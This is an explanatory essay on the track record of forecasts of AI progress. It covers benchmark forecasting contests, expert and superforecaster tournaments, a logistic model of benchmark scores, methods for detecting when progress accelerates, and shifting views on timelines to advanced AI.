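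A more practical reply was that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Governments could likewise choose a somewhat arbitrary achievement in advance and prepare to act when AI reached it. This could work even if experts still disagreed about what the achievement meant.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, later provided a small test of the argument. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether AI that could win a gold medal there would simply be AGI. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, and Patel conceded in a 2026 interview titled *Grant Sanderson* that there had been no "aha" moment.

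### Contests on AI benchmarks

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt set up a forecasting contest with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores, so Steinhardt could check whether they had considered the actual result plausible.

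One benchmark was MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems on which the best model had scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for 2022 and slightly over 50% for 2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly high. But *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that a model had already reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, the forecasters predicted 57.1% and the best model scored about 68%. The forecasters had given scores this high on either benchmark a very low probability. Progress was also faster than they expected on recognising actions in video, but slower on classifying images altered to fool the model.

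Carelessness alone does not explain the forecasters' errors. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. In 2022, a model reached a score at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

However, Google published the 50.3% result for its Minerva model on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Because a single result can decide whether a forecast looks too fast or too slow, any one question is weak evidence of how well forecasters anticipate progress.

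Forecasters did better the following year. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that both results fell comfortably within the ranges he had predicted, though he had slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well, while Hypermind was again far too low on MMLU. One forecaster commented that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. A few people therefore already knew some of what surprised the others.

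### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants included experts in the subjects covered and superforecasters, people with excellent records on general questions. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of four AI questions an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups did worst on the Olympiad gold medal, which superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

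The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Their errors on AI therefore did not reflect a general tendency to underestimate technological progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, it asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. When the survey opened, AI could manage about one and a half hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, but that METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

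The table compares these forecasts with two others. The first comes from the AI Digest website's survey for 2025, which Epoch AI scored in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The writer Benjamin Todd made the second as a member of the institute's panel, and later checked it in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers.

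| Question | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU score, June 2022 | 2021 | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2022 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Survey for 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | August 2025 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
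| Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

Most of the errors came from forecasters expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did. Todd found the same over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, experts were somewhat closer, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Advances these leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

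But the forecasts in the AI Digest's survey were mostly close, though about 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. And the errors are not independent, because a few advances, such as Minerva and the reasoning models, made many forecasts wrong at once.

### Whether a straight line does better

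In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy but still did not beat the trend rule. These results cover all 38 questions, many about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so they don't show that extending the trend works as well for AI.

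For AI, the difficulty is choosing which trend to extend. In 2021 the MATH benchmark had only a few scores, and they were close to zero. Todd had a trend to extend, but in early 2025 it was still unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Many of his forecasts were roughly halfway between the old pace and the new one, and they were too low because the new pace continued. Extending the recent trend would have been more accurate than his judgement here. But a new paradigm would break the trend, so extending the old trend would not predict it.

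AI systems may now be able to help forecast advances. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in September 2026 an AI won Metaculus's seasonal contest for the first time. Developers can test such a system repeatedly on a past event by giving it only the information available beforehand, which is impossible with a person who remembers what happened. However, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cautions that nobody yet knows how well this success carries over to less conventional questions. There have also been too few paradigm shifts to provide much practice.

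### Mathematics as a test case

In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey about future milestones. By Todd's account, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result on 8 September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, gave such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the author thought the forecast had failed, though on a closer look it was more ambiguous. By late November AI had produced hundreds of results and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

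Todd says he was wrong because he did not expect models to master FrontierMath so quickly, and because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Because of that possible gap, even a perfect forecast of progress on FrontierMath would have left him unsure when models would solve their first famous problem.

The surprise could have come from a new method or from an existing trend passing a threshold. The shape of benchmark scores makes the two easy to confuse. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model a score as

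score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

If ability improves steadily, so that *α*(*C* − *D*) rises from −6 to −3, 0 and 3 in successive years, the score rises from 0.2% to 5%, 50% and 95%. Someone who watched only the score would see little change in the first year and large jumps in the next two. Measured by *α*(*C* − *D*), the rise on FrontierMath from 40% to 94% in 2026 was about as large as a rise from 3% to 40%.

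Proofs of open problems have an even sharper threshold, because a proof with one gap that nobody can fill doesn't count. Most of the public evidence suggests that an existing trend passed such a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI made major advances within a few months of each other, which is more likely if they were following similar methods than if one had a secret breakthrough. METR's time horizons were also already growing fast. But METR's study of Anthropic suggests that the underlying pace had risen too, which may explain some of the surprise. Some may also have come from a change in method that outsiders can't see, because the companies reveal little about how they train their models.

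### Who changed their minds

Patel had long been sceptical of very short timelines. In 2025 he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. His main reason was that language models do not learn on the job as people do, by picking up small improvements while they work. Vox quotes him as saying there seemed to be no easy way to add this ability.

On 13 November 2026 Patel published an essay that moved his forecast much earlier. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, "and possibly only a couple of months" (quoted in Buntz, *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*), and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still rejects the idea that a model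 like GPT-6 could already automate all office work.

Patel changed his mind a week before the Riemann proof, so he was not reacting to that one result. But this is one person's judgement, and it depends on how well progress in mathematics, where AI has improved fastest, predicts progress in work that is harder to check.

Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, with a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. His view fits the other half of the forecasting record, in which most people have so far been right to expect little change in the wider economy. Full automation also requires AI to do physical work, so it could come well after AI surpasses the best human experts at everything else. Erdil still gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, or roughly 10% a year. Patel reports that Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, agreed that even the lower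 probability calls for serious planning.

Erdil's forecast is slower than Patel's and Kokotajlo's but faster than that of the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and expected this to happen around 2050 if it happened at all. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The experts answered before the summer's mathematical results, and some may since have moved closer to Erdil's view.

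### How soon a speed-up would show

Forecasters who can't predict a faster trend might at least notice it soon after it starts. To find out how soon, Ho and colleagues created artificial data in which they knew when progress sped up. In a typical simulation, developers released 600 models over ten years, and the models' abilities began improving twice as fast at the start of 2027. The 30 benchmarks became harder at a steady rate. Each model was tested on a random quarter of them, and the team discarded scores below 5% or above 95%.

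The team then estimated every model's ability from the scores alone and fitted a line with one bend to the estimates for the best models. The method reported an acceleration if the slope increased enough at the bend. With a moderate amount of random noise, it detected the doubling within two to three months. With eight times as much noise, detection took about four times as long on average.

The method also raised false alarms, reporting an acceleration 38% of the time on average when nothing had changed. Suppose progress had really doubled in 10 out of 100 cases, and the method detected all 10. It would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so less than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

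On real data, the method found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024. This was just below the twofold increase the team required, so it would not have raised an alarm. Nearly a year after that date, Todd was still unsure whether the faster pace would last, which suggests detection takes longer in practice than in the simulation.

A three-month delay in detecting an acceleration matters little if progress has only doubled, because models will be three months ahead of the old trend. If progress has become eight times as fast, models will have made two years' worth of ordinary progress before anyone notices. In the simulations, larger accelerations took almost as long to detect as smaller ones.

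The simulation also assumed that developers release about 60 models a year and that outsiders can test them. Outsiders would have no scores for a single system kept inside one laboratory. In Byrnes's scenario, even a published version of the new method would do worse than language models on most tests until late in its development, so it would not affect the trend among the best models.

### When the tests wear out

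Tests stop being useful once models do well on them. In the formula above, raising *α*(*C* − *D*) from −0.5 to 0.5 increases the score by 24 points, from 38% to 62%. Raising it by the same amount from 3 to 4 adds only 3 points, from 95% to 98%, a gain that a few badly written questions could hide. FrontierMath, published in late 2024, had almost reached this stage by September 2026.

New tests have the opposite problem, because when nearly every model scores close to zero, researchers can't tell whether the test is slightly too hard for current models or far beyond them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Combining tests of different difficulty helps, but researchers still have to keep writing harder ones.

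Good reasoning tests are getting harder to design. According to a May 2026 newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page, new ones will have to give up at least one convenient quality, such as being short, being easy to grade or using only text. Longer tasks that are harder to grade cost more to run and produce noisier scores, and noise delayed detection most in the simulations.

### Telling a new trend from an old one

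Several observations could show whether a surprising result comes from an existing trend or from the start of a new one:

| What to observe | Existing trend passing a threshold | Start of a new trend |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that give partial credit | Stay on the earlier line while complete solutions jump | Rise above the line on several unrelated tests |
| Compute needed to match an older model | Falls at about the usual rate | Falls much faster, especially in large training runs |
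| Who can produce the result | Several companies within months | One group, while others using the old method fall behind |
| Where the improvement appears | Mostly in skills that developers trained for | Also in skills that the old method learned badly |

None of these is decisive alone. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year, but their estimates range from no fall to fiftyfold, so only a very large departure from the trend would stand out. Single comparisons can also mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that gain were repeated every month, efficiency would improve 244-million-fold in a year.

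The observations are more convincing if people write down beforehand what they expect, as Yudkowsky asked the panel to do. Erdil has done this for 2027, when he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and to control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. If a robot does this after training on a huge number of examples, current methods will have improved about as he expects. A robot that had never handled clothes but learned to fold them in an afternoon by watching someone would be much better evidence of a new way of learning, even if it folded slowly.
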